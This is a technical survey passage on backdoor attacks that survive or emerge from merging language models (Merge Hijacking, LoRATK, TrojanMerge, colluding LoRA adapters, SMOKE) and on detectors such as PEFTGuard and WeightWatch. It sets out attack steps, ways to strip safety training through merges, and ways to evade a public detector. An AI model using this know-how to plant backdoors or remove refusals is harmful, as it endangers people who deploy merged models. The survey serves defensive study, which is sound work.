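Dilution can be just as destructive to backdoors in language models. Yuan and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in Llama-3-8B that worked on every triggered input. After they merged this model with two clean ones, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Their own four-stage attack, Merge Hijacking, is designed to survive such a merge.

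1. The attacker fine-tunes two copies of the base model on a mixture of practice tasks, one with poisoned examples and one without. Their difference is β. The trigger produces the same output in all of the practice tasks, so β should depend little on any one of them.
2. The attacker randomly deletes some of β's entries, mostly small ones, and enlarges the rest to compensate.
3. The attacker amplifies what is left of β and adds it to the base model.
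4. Starting from these altered weights, the attacker fine-tunes the model on the advertised task, again with some poisoned examples. This gives the upload a useful ability while keeping the backdoor in place.

LoBAM already used amplification. The important additions are the practice tasks, meant to make the backdoor work on tasks the attacker has never seen, and the final round of training, which repairs the advertised ability after β has disturbed it.

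Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. The malicious model's advertised task was judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). One clean model was trained to judge whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and the other to recognise hate speech in tweets. The trigger was a rare two-letter word, and the attack counted as successful only if the model then produced one fixed word unrelated to any of the tasks.

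The merging algorithms were task arithmetic, DARE and two relatives. Model Breadcrumbs removes both the very large and the very small changes from each task vector before adding them. DELLA deletes changes at random like DARE, but is more likely to delete small ones. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with success rates covering all three tasks and all four algorithms:

| Attack | Success before merging | Success after merging | MRPC accuracy after task arithmetic |
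|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 0% | 67.0% |
| LoBAM, lower amplification | 100% | 0–0.4% | 54.6% |
| LoBAM, higher amplification | 100% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 92–100% | 74.4% |

Merge Hijacking's attack success rate was 100% with task arithmetic and lowest with Model Breadcrumbs, at about 92%. Model Breadcrumbs deletes unusually large weight changes, so it may have removed some of the entries that the attack amplified. After merging with task arithmetic, accuracy on the two clean models' tasks was within one percentage point of the accuracy when all the merged models were clean.

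The BadMerging row doesn't show whether merging dilutes a backdoor, because the attack had already failed before the merge. Yuan and colleagues think BadMerging's feature-interpolation loss doesn't suit networks that generate text. They also left out the attack's optimised trigger, which is a large part of the original method.

LoBAM shows that crude amplification can badly damage a model's accuracy. At the higher setting, the backdoor survived the merge every time, but the merged model's accuracy fell to 50.6% on MRPC, about chance for a task with two possible answers, and from 85.8% to 60.8% on hate speech. The uploaded model did even worse on its own, answering 6% of the MRPC questions correctly at the lower amplification and none at the higher. Scores this far below chance suggest that the model had stopped giving either of the permitted answers. Anyone who tested such a model before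 merging it would discard it.

The BadNets trigger no longer worked after the merge, but accuracy on MRPC was almost ten points lower than in the clean merge. A poisoned vector can therefore make the merged model worse even if dilution has disabled the backdoor.

Results were similar on the other two models, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, where Merge Hijacking succeeded 89% to 100% of the time and BadNets fell to 0%. The Model Breadcrumbs figures for Qwen and Mistral are identical to the decimal place on all three tasks, which would be unlikely for two separate models and may be a copying error. LoBAM at the lower amplification, however, survived much better on these models than on Llama, with success rates of 72% to 88%, so the same amplification factor doesn't make a backdoor equally resistant to dilution in every language model.

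### What Merge Hijacking depends on

Yuan and colleagues also raised the number of merged tasks from two to six. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs declined for both the clean and the backdoored merges. The attacker's amplification evidently kept enough of β in the merge for the backdoor to work even as the malicious model's share shrank.

Another experiment merged three models and varied only the malicious model's share, dividing the rest equally between the two clean ones. The backdoor still worked well at a share of 0.2. When the share was very small, the backdoor failed on most inputs, but the model was also bad at the malicious vector's advertised task. A user could therefore disable the backdoor by making the vector's share small enough, but would lose the ability they downloaded it for. Shares above one third hurt the other two tasks.

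Without the deletion stage, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 33%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to noise in β that the deletion removes. Without the final fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked every time, but accuracy on QNLI fell from 84.6% to 72.2%. Increasing the number of practice datasets from one to four raised the success rate from about 87% to 100%.

When Yuan and colleagues didn't amplify β, the backdoor never worked on MRPC after merging but always worked on the other two tasks. This is hard to explain, because MRPC was the advertised task and the attacker had trained the backdoor on it directly. Perhaps the upload's training on MRPC examples reinforced the normal answers so strongly that the weakened backdoor couldn't override them. They don't discuss the discrepancy, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating dilution as a single number for the whole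 model.

These experiments used only 500 training examples for each task. Models trained on much more data may have larger task vectors, which could disturb the backdoor more. Yuan and colleagues also tested a merge with two published mathematics models, one of them from NVIDIA, using Llama 3.1-8B as the base. The attack succeeded on 81% of triggered MRPC inputs and 77% of triggered problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. These rates are clearly lower than in the laboratory merges, but high enough to be dangerous. In a separate merge with a published coding model, the attack succeeded on 97% of GSM8K problems and 93% of programming problems.

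### Why BadTV and BadNets give different results

Hsu and colleagues report high success rates for their own attack, BadTV, on five language models, including Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B. Yuan and colleagues saw the success rate of BadNets fall to 0% on those two models, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. BadTV is a different attack, with one backdoor for when the task vector is added and another for when it is subtracted, but the two experiments also differ in ways that have little to do with the attacker's skill.

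In the BadTV setting, the user chooses a λ for the downloaded vector alone. If λ is near 1, almost all of β goes into the model. In the three-way merge of Yuan and colleagues, each vector had a share of about a third. A backdoor that needs half of β to work would therefore succeed in the BadTV setting with λ near 1 but fail in the three-way merge.

The target output also differs. BadTV's attacker wants the model to choose a wrong class label, such as "negative" for a positive review, which is already a plausible output. Yuan and colleagues required one fixed word that a clean model would almost never produce. Suppose the correct label scores 10, the wrong label 7 and the fixed word −5. A diluted backdoor that adds 4 to its target's score raises the wrong label to 11, enough to produce it, but raises the fixed word only to −1. Yuan and colleagues also found that the success of Merge Hijacking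 declined as the target text grew longer.

If the attacker's target is a wrong label, a clean model's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks, so even a backdoor that no longer works at all would tend to score above 0%. These mistakes don't count as successes when the target is an unrelated fixed word.

Yuan and colleagues tested Merge Hijacking with flipped labels as the target, and the success rate was about 96%, compared with 100% when the target was a fixed word. The target evidently makes little difference when a backdoor is strong enough to survive the merge. They did not report the same comparison for BadNets. It would have been more informative there, because a weak backdoor might still flip a label.

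More vectors do not always mean more dilution. Hsu and colleagues, who work mainly with CLIP, also combined their backdoored vector with three and with seven benign vectors. Seven vectors at a high λ cut the attack success rate sharply, but performance on the clean tasks suffered too. A high λ leaves β at nearly full strength, so dilution by scaling cannot be the reason. A more likely one is that eight large changes together move the weights so far from the base model that their effects no longer add up, and the backdoor breaks down along with everything else. A user would gain little from this kind of protection. (Merging with clean models as a deliberate defence needs a λ at which the model remains useful.)

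### Merging the backdoor before the upload

An attacker can avoid much of this uncertainty by merging before the user does. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, studied an attacker who trains one LoRA adapter containing only a backdoor, merges it into each of many useful adapters made by other people without further training, and publishes the results as new adapters. Each one gets its advertised ability from an honest fine-tuner's work, so the attacker needs neither the training data nor any skill at the task.

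The attack exploits how people use adapters. Few users have a reason to download a stranger's complete language model when well-known companies offer tested ones, but a small adapter for a particular task is easy to try. On Hugging Face, LoRA accounted for more than 92% of the shared adapters for each of four popular models that Liu and colleagues examined.

The backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, and not the attention layers, which combine information from different words. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives some evidence for this choice. A backdoored mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B inserted the attacker's chosen brand name into 92.5% of the relevant answers. Removing the adapter's feed-forward part cut this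 to 35%, while the adapter's score on a mathematics test stayed at about 30%. Removing any single attention component had a much smaller effect, though the comparison is a little uneven because the feed-forward part can contain several matrices and each attention component only one. The stable mathematics score suggests that the backdoor and the useful ability lay largely in different parts of the adapter.

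This separation should reduce interference in a merge. If the useful adapter changes only attention layers, the two adapters have no weights in common, so they cannot cancel each other. If it also changes feed-forward layers, they overlap only in those layers. The merge is a plain weighted combination of the adapters, which Hugging Face's software provides as a standard function.

The 2025 experiments cover Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The useful adapters had learned medical question answering, programming or commonsense reasoning, which the study tests with eight benchmarks. The backdoors covered three kinds of harmful behaviour, including one that makes the model ignore its safety training, each with three kinds of trigger. Liu and colleagues report that the merged adapters kept both their task performance and their backdoors to "a reasonable level". This claim is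 more modest than the near-perfect rates reported for Merge Hijacking, but the attacker can produce many adapters with little effort and doesn't need all of them to work well.

The attacker can also test each finished adapter and discard those whose backdoor fails, which is impossible when the user does the merging. A user who installs one of these adapters alone at the default strength gets the same weights the attacker tested, so the backdoor is not diluted further. If the user merges it with more adapters, the backdoor is diluted again, and its survival depends on how far its strength after the attacker's merge exceeds the minimum it needs to work.

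## Harmful behaviour that appears only after merging

The attacks described so far put a working backdoor into the upload and are designed to keep it working after the merge. Another kind of attack splits the harmful change between two uploads. The harmful behaviour appears only when a user merges both, so even a tester who knows the trigger won't see it when testing either upload alone.

To see how this is possible, suppose a model has two weights and refuses a harmful request as long as they add up to less than 1.

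| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Refuses |
| Base model plus vector A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Base model plus vector B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Base model plus A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Complies |

Each vector moves the model part of the way to the threshold at which it complies. A tester who looks only at responses can't tell whether the vectors' contributions add up to 0.2 or 0.7, because the model refuses in both cases. When the scaling factor λ is 0.5 for both vectors, the contributions add up to 0.7 and the model still refuses, but it complies once λ passes 0.8.

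In this example a tester could expose vector A by adding it at double strength, which brings the sum to 1.2. This test would fail if the behaviour depended on the product of the two weights and both started at zero, because adding A alone would leave the product at zero for any λ.

### MergeBackdoor

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MergeBackdoor that builds such pairs. Before merging, each part performs its own task about as accurately as a normally trained model, and the trigger has no effect on it. After merging, the trigger works almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs is close to that of a clean merge.

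The experiments covered ViT (an image classifier), BERT (a small language model often used to classify text) and two larger language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. They used twelve datasets, six of images and six of text. The two parts of each ViT or BERT pair had learned different tasks, such as classifying small photographs and classifying handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues merged the parts by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and DARE.

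They report attack success rates "at a random-guessing level" before merging and nearly 100% afterwards. With ten categories, random guessing would give about 10%, so the rate before merging doesn't necessarily mean that the trigger had any effect.

In further tests on ViT and BERT, the trigger kept working under different scaling factors as long as the merged model performed well on its normal tasks. It also worked when clean models were included in the merge. But the attacker has to supply both parts, and the trigger has to appear in the input.

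### Losing safety training without a trigger

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack that needs no trigger. It targets the training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Once a user has merged the two parts, the model answers many such requests even when they are worded normally. The merge itself switches the behaviour on, so strictly speaking this isn't a backdoor.

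For each of three model families, they altered two fine-tuned models and merged them. The harmful score is the share of requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, that the model answered harmfully:

| Harmful score | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Second model, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
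| First model, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the altered models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged models are clearly dangerous, but the harmful behaviour is easier to detect in the separate parts than Li and colleagues suggest when they call the parts comparable to the original models. Even before merging, both Llama 2 parts and one Llama 3 part were much more harmful than the originals, and a tester who compared them would notice.

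The claim does hold for the Mistral models, but the attack damaged their abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 64.1% for both originals to 48.1% and 49.7%. Someone who carefully tested both safety and ability would notice a problem with each of the three pairs.

The choice of merging method made little difference. Harmful scores were 74% to 80% with DARE, 66% to 88% with TIES-Merging and 61% to 80% with KnOTS, which aligns the models' weight changes before combining them. These figures are close to a worst case because Li and colleagues searched for the merge settings that produced the most harm.

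The attack was much weaker under some settings. Harm was low when λ was 0.4 or less, rose sharply near 0.6 and peaked at 1, which roughly fits the threshold example. The attack worked best when both parts had similar shares. On Mistral, the harmful score was 84.8% with a 60:40 split and 46.9% with a 90:10 split. When DARE deleted 80% of the changes, the score on Llama 3 fell to 14.2%, but on Mistral it stayed above 63% at every deletion rate.

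Li and colleagues tried only one defence, a merging method from Hammoud and colleagues (2024) that uses safety data to choose each model's share. It gave one model nearly all the weight and the other nearly none. They count this as a failure because the user doesn't get a balanced merge. That seems too harsh, because the result is almost the same as one model alone and so should be much safer than an even merge, although the user loses the other model's ability. They report no harmful score for the merged model.

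### Colluding adapters

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, hid the parts better by using LoRA adapters. One adapter writes in the style of Shakespeare and the other solves mathematics problems. Loaded alone, neither adapter made any of the three language models tested give a harmful answer to AdvBench requests. With both adapters loaded, the models answered 80% to 91% of the requests harmfully according to one automated judge, and 98% to 100% according to another.

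The attack was trained on other requests from AdvBench, so a different set, HarmBench, provides a fairer test. These are the shares of harmful answers, using the judge that gave the lower figures:

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

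MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original models' scores, whether Ding loaded one adapter or both. The ability test that would expose the Mistral parts of TrojanMerge would therefore not flag these adapters.

Only the matching pair of adapters produced the large jump in harmful answers, so merging in general was not the cause. On Llama3-8B, an unrelated coding adapter gave 16.0% harmful answers alone, 16.4% when merged with the style adapter and 4.3% when merged with the mathematics adapter.

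Ding also measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer. Each adapter alone raised this probability somewhat but left refusals intact, like the sum of 0.7 in the example. A tester with access to these probabilities might see a warning sign, but ordinary fine-tuning could shift them too.

In the main tests, Ding added both adapters at full strength. The measurements suggest that small changes in λ would not stop the attack, but Ding did not test TIES-Merging or DARE, so there is less evidence on merging methods than for TrojanMerge.

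Combining adapters can also trigger an attack in image generators. In *LoRango* (2026), a matched pair of adapters for Stable Diffusion changed the picture as the attacker intended in about 98% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for either adapter alone and 0.5% for mismatched pairs. The success rate stayed at 87% or higher when four unrelated adapters were also loaded.

### Whether a user would pick both parts

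Almost nobody would combine the two adapters by chance. If a user picks five adapters at random from 10,000 that fit the same base model, the probability of getting one particular pair is about 1 in 5 million. The attacker has to give people a reason to combine them, and Ding suggests that an attacker might present them as a matching set. This is plausible because a user who likes one adapter may well try its companion, but a cautious tester would also know to check that pair first.

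Dividing the harmful change among more adapters makes the attack harder to carry out, because each extra adapter is another download that the victim might skip. On Llama3-8B, going from two adapters to three raised the share of harmful answers from 60.5% to 65.4%, but a fourth did not raise it further.

An attacker has most reason to split a backdoor across separate uploads when a hosting site or a careful user tests each one thoroughly. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users often deploy a downloaded adapter after no more than a quick check. Against such users, a single backdoored vector is simpler and doesn't depend on a second download.

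SMOKE, an attack described in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), largely removes the need for a second malicious part. It uses one malicious model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After the user merges it with models that share its base but that the attacker has never seen, the trigger makes the merged model comply.

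The attack was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B by merging the malicious model with one or two public models. Alone, the malicious model refused all 120 harmful test requests. After merging, the trigger overcame refusals 86% to 96% of the time. Under a stricter judge that counted only actually harmful answers, the success rate was 72% to 86%.

The threshold example helps explain why one part can be enough. With the trigger present, the malicious model is already close to complying, say at a sum of 0.95, and the other vectors push it over the threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that the distance to the threshold can't exceed the length of the change that merging adds. They don't prove that an ordinary vector will push in the right direction, so the evidence that SMOKE works comes from the experiments.

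The attacker also gives the upload a believable purpose by advertising it as a model that improves safety. When Chen and colleagues added it to a merge of a coding model and a multilingual model, the safety score without the trigger rose from 74% to 83%, which would reassure a user who ran that test. However, the merge's coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%.

SMOKE is the most realistic of these attacks because the victim only has to choose one compromised model and merge it with another. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hugging Face. However, the results for SMOKE date from October 2026 and come from the team that designed the attack.

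### Losing safety by accident

A merged model can lose its safety training without any attacker, as Hammoud and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. Wang and colleagues compare that case to pouring sewage into beer, and their own attack to dropping Mentos into cola. A safety test before the merge will catch a model that is unsafe by itself, but it will miss two parts that are harmful only in combination.

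Later results suggest that merging a few safe models usually produces a safe model. In the TrojanMerge experiments, unaltered pairs were about as safe after merging as before. In Chen and colleagues' clean merges, harmful requests succeeded less than 7% of the time, with or without the trigger.

Larger merges may behave differently. Chen and colleagues merged up to seven Qwen-3.5-9B models with λ = 1, each of which refused at least 95% of harmful requests on its own. Without the trigger, merges of two to five models refused every harmful request, but 24% of harmful requests succeeded with six models and 93% with seven.

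They suspect that the vectors interfered with one another, and that λ = 1 was too high for so many. One of the models was always malicious, and they did not repeat the experiment with a clean model in its place, so this isn't a pure case of accidental loss. But SMOKE trains the model to keep refusing when the trigger is absent, so the attacker presumably didn't intend this failure. Testing the seven models separately would not have revealed this failure.

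### Testing the final merge

A hosting site can test every upload but not every combination of uploads. A set of n vectors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten vectors make 45 pairs, while 10,000 make about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. If users choose among just three scaling factors for each vector, every pair has nine versions.

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Only adapters with the same base model can be combined, but that still leaves far too many pairs to test them all.

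The user's job is much easier, because they only need to test the combination they are going to run, with their own merging method and scaling factors. They have to repeat the test whenever they add a vector or change λ.

This test can be short for attacks without a trigger. If a merged model answers 60% of harmful requests, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing ten independent ones in a row. A user who tried a few dozen harmful requests on the merged model would almost certainly detect TrojanMerge or Ding's colluding adapters.

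MergeBackdoor and SMOKE are harder to find because the user doesn't know the trigger, but Wang et al. and Chen et al. both recommend checking the merged model. Two detectors that missed the backdoor in SMOKE's upload found it after merging.

When a merge of ten vectors fails a safety test, the user can look for the cause by leaving out one vector at a time, which takes ten more merges. If two of the vectors are harmful only in combination, removing either one should make the model refuse harmful requests again, so the search would identify both. If the merge fails because it contains too many vectors, removing almost any one of them might help.

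## Looking for a backdoor in the weights of a vector

A user who had the backdoor vector β could see the attack as a list of weight changes. But computing β requires a clean model trained on the same task, and users download a vector because they don't have such a model.

The nearest substitute is another person's clean vector for the same task. It doesn't help much, because clean vectors also differ from one another. At the average similarity of 0.56 that Pawlak and colleagues found for CIFAR100, subtracting one clean vector from another of equal length leaves a remainder about 94% as long as either of them, even with no backdoor present. Averaging nine clean vectors before the subtraction cuts the remainder to about 70%. More vectors hardly reduce it further, because random variation from the downloaded vector's own training remains. A backdoor with a tenth of the vector's length would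 not stand out in a remainder of that size.

Detectors therefore look for a property that backdoored vectors have and clean vectors lack, whatever their task. This property can be a single number, such as the vector's length, or a pattern that a classifier learns from hundreds of examples.

### Length, spectrum and singular values

Hsu and colleagues tried several simple measurements on BadTV vectors for CLIP image classifiers.

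The simplest measurement is the norm, which is the vector's length. A backdoor does not necessarily make the vector much longer, even though it is something extra to learn. For GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, the clean vector had a norm of 328.95, and two poisoned vectors, made with different kinds of trigger, had norms of 327.25 and 328.96.

Geometry explains why the norm reveals so little. If β is at right angles to the clean part, then

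‖τ_bd‖² = ‖τ_clean‖² + ‖β‖².

A β of length 33, a tenth of the clean part's length, would raise the norm by half a percent, from 329 to 330.6. Slightly longer training without a backdoor could cause the same increase. Hsu and colleagues give the norm of only one clean vector, which isn't enough to tell how much the norms of clean vectors vary.

Checking the norm is more likely to expose attacks that amplify β. Multiplying the same β by five would make the whole vector 12% longer. But the training method can change the length far more. In the LoBAM experiments, full fine-tuning made the malicious vector about 24 times as long as LoRA did. An attacker could also shrink the finished vector slightly to give it an ordinary length, which would slightly weaken both the ability and the backdoor.

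A spectrum gives more detail by breaking a block of weights into component patterns and listing how strong each one is. Hsu and colleagues found that the spectra of a clean and a backdoored vector were nearly indistinguishable in a block of attention weights.

Singular values are a similar list, with patterns computed from the matrix itself. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix can be written as a sum,

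ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. The singular value σ is the strength of that term, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. A backdoor ties one trigger to one response, so it might appear as a single unusually strong term.

Hsu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the singular values of a backdoored and a clean vector, and between those of two clean vectors. The results differed by less than 0.2, which they count as no useful difference. That conclusion is a little hasty, because singular values are never negative and are always listed from largest to smallest, so even quite different lists have a high cosine similarity. For example, the invented lists (10, 5, 1) and (6, 6, 5) have a similarity of 0.86. A gap close to 0.2 would therefore be large, and it would be useless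 for detection only if the similarity varied about as much from one pair of clean vectors to another.

Comparing whole vectors is no more promising as a way to find a backdoor. Suppose a user compares a downloaded vector with clean vectors for the same task, and the usual cosine similarity is 0.56. A backdoor at right angles to all of them would lower the similarity to 0.557 if it were a tenth as long as the clean part of the download, and only to 0.50 if it were half as long.

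A backdoor vector β could also look ordinary on its own. Pawlak and colleagues measured sparsity on a scale that gives 0 when all entries are the same size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero. On CIFAR100, clean task vectors scored 0.327 and backdoor vectors scored 0.330 to 0.333. Sparse backdoor vectors scored noticeably higher, at 0.53 to 0.55, but a user never sees them alone. The attacker adds them to an ordinary task vector, whose many small entries replace the zeros.

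### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Hsu and colleagues also scored images by their CLIP features. They ran the backdoored model on clean images of the attacker's target class and measured how well the features matched the name of that class. For triggered images, they measured the match with the name of the victim class. This score had an AUROC of 0.3743.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two backdoored items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

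An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to put the groups in the wrong order. Reversing the score, so that low values count as suspicious, raises the AUROC from 0.3743 to 0.6257. The reversed score would rank about 63 of 100 pairs correctly, which is weak but better than chance. A tester would have to choose the direction using other backdoors, because choosing it after seeing the answers can give even a useless score an AUROC of 0.5 or more.

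A user couldn't calculate this score, because it requires images with the attacker's trigger. It also compares images rather than vectors, so it provides little evidence about whether a backdoor can be detected from the weights alone.

### A classifier trained on adapters

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones, instead of choosing a measurement in advance. (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) They trained 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and released them publicly as PADBench. For most combinations of base model, task and attack, they made 250 adapters of each kind, used 400 of the 500 to develop the classifier and tested it on the other 100.

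PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's B and A matrices together, so its input has the same shape whatever the rank. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices, two from each of the 32 attention layers, with about a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer scans the matrices for local patterns and compresses them, and later layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. The classifier doesn't need to know the trigger, and it never runs the language model, so it needs no test prompts.

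On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard was 98.3% to 100% accurate across eleven combinations of dataset and attack. The triggers included rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Accuracy was also above 98% on six other language models. PEFTGuard was still 97% accurate when trained on only 100 adapters.

With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, the backdoors mostly failed, with an average attack success rate of 11%. A PEFTGuard classifier trained on such adapters still recognised every backdoored one. It evidently picks up traces of the poisoned training data even when the backdoor barely works. This is useful for catching weak backdoors, but the traces could also be incidental, such as the effect of the toxic answers in this particular training set. The classifier might then wrongly flag a clean adapter trained on unusual text.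 Tests on PADBench can't show whether this happens, because its clean adapters come from the same few datasets as the backdoored ones.

### Attacks the classifier has not seen

A hosting site has to detect attacks for which it has no labelled examples. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B adapters for classifying news articles, leaving one of four attacks out of the backdoor classifier's training. The table gives the accuracy on the omitted attack, where guessing would score 50%.

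| Missing attack | Best classifier trained on one other attack | Classifier trained on the three others |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 56.7% | 90% |
| Fixed sentence | 61.3% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 54.3% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 95.3% | 95% |

Classifiers trained on only one attack mostly failed on the others, partly because their cut-offs were in the wrong place. The classifier trained on fixed sentences was only 64% accurate on biblical style, even though it ranked the adapters almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.965. Finding the right cut-off takes labelled examples of the new attack, which a defender lacks.

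Extra variety accounts for only part of the results in the right-hand column. Sun and colleagues also used contrastive learning, which trains the classifier to represent adapters with the same label similarly, and averaged the weights of three classifiers. On the sentence-structure attack, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% without contrastive learning and to 68% without the averaging.

These figures are encouraging, but the test was easier than screening adapters on a public hosting site. The clean adapters for each dataset were the same for all four attacks, so only the backdoored adapters in the test were of a new kind. Sun and colleagues also tested transfer between adapter ranks and training methods, but not between tasks, and such a site hosts adapters for thousands of purposes.

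A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters transferred to three LoRA variants with at least 99% accuracy, but on a fourth, AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUROC was 0.000. It scored every clean AdaLoRA adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would separate the two groups perfectly, but a defender without labelled AdaLoRA examples would have no reason to reverse them.

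A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier. PADBench also contains only backdoors from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, and none from attacks designed for merging, such as LoBAM and Merge Hijacking. PEFTGuard uses only the attention layers, so its classifier would have to include the feed-forward layers to have a chance of finding the backdoor that the LoRATK attack puts there.

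### Attackers who know the classifier

PADBench is public, so an attacker can train a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust a backdoored adapter until the copy labels it clean. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B adapters for film reviews, assuming the attacker also knew the classifier's training settings. Random noise never fooled PEFTGuard, even when it was strong enough to damage the language model. Changes calculated to mislead the copy worked much better.

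In one version, PEFTGuard classified 65% of the altered adapters as clean. Their accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%, but their attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 79%. In a stronger version, every adapter passed PEFTGuard and accuracy was again 97%, but the average attack success rate dropped to 46%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker loses a lot of performance by evading the classifier, which they call robust. Their results don't support this very well. A backdoor that works 79% of the time in an accurate model is still a serious attack. The 46% average also has a standard deviation of 48 points, close to the largest possible for rates between 0 and 100%, so many of the altered adapters must have kept almost their whole backdoor while many others lost it. An attacker can test them all and upload one that still works.

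A hosting site could make evasion harder by keeping its classifier and training set private. The attacker would then have to build a substitute classifier and hope that an adapter that evades it also evades the original.

### Reading the leading singular directions

The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) requires no labelled examples of backdoors. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates the singular directions of the difference. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each layer's attention output and 20 from its feed-forward output, or 40 per layer.

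These directions show what fine-tuning changed most, but not which changes are malicious. To find out, Zhong and Raghunathan monitor the model as it runs. For each direction, their program, WeightWatch, records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary use. It flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include the new value.

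The tests of WeightWatch used language models that ignored their safety training when a trigger was present. The backdoors came from LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning. After calibration on ordinary conversations, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs in nine setups, with fewer than 1% false alarms on ordinary test questions. These rates are per input, so they don't measure how often the method would identify a backdoored vector before anyone installs it.

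The results apply to the first appearance of a trigger. Because the range widens after each flag, a second input with the same trigger may pass. If the trigger occurs during calibration, the program may treat it as normal from the start.

The false-alarm rate falls as the program processes more inputs. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has at most about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. Actual rates can fall faster, because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once.

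In one of the models, which had a backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its layer's attention output. A test for one unusually large singular value could easily miss such a direction, which makes the negative result for BadTV's singular values less surprising.

The ranking matters less for LoRA adapters. A rank-8 adapter changes each matrix in at most eight directions, so the top 20 include all of them. A full task vector can have thousands of directions per matrix, so a backdoor could lie outside the top 20.

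The same directions can help an auditor before deployment. In publicly released models, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed their findings for one model, OLMo, against its published training data. The effects of such training are easier to recognise than a backdoor because they appear on ordinary inputs. To learn what a direction for a secret trigger does, an auditor would need an input that activates it.

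### Why BadTV's negative results still stand

PEFTGuard's success may seem to contradict Hsu and colleagues, who found no reliable sign of a backdoor in the weights. The type of model doesn't explain the disagreement, since PEFTGuard was also 99.7% accurate on LoRA adapters for ViT, an image classifier, when the trigger was a white square.

The amount of information each method uses is a better explanation. Hsu and colleagues reduced each vector to a norm or a list of singular values and compared the result with those of clean vectors. PEFTGuard's classifier uses every entry of the matrices it covers and learns from hundreds of labelled examples that share a base model and usually a task. When Sun and colleagues replaced its convolutional layer with plain averaging, accuracy on the news adapters fell from 98% to 50%. A coarse summary can therefore lose a strong sign of poisoning that is present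 in the weights.

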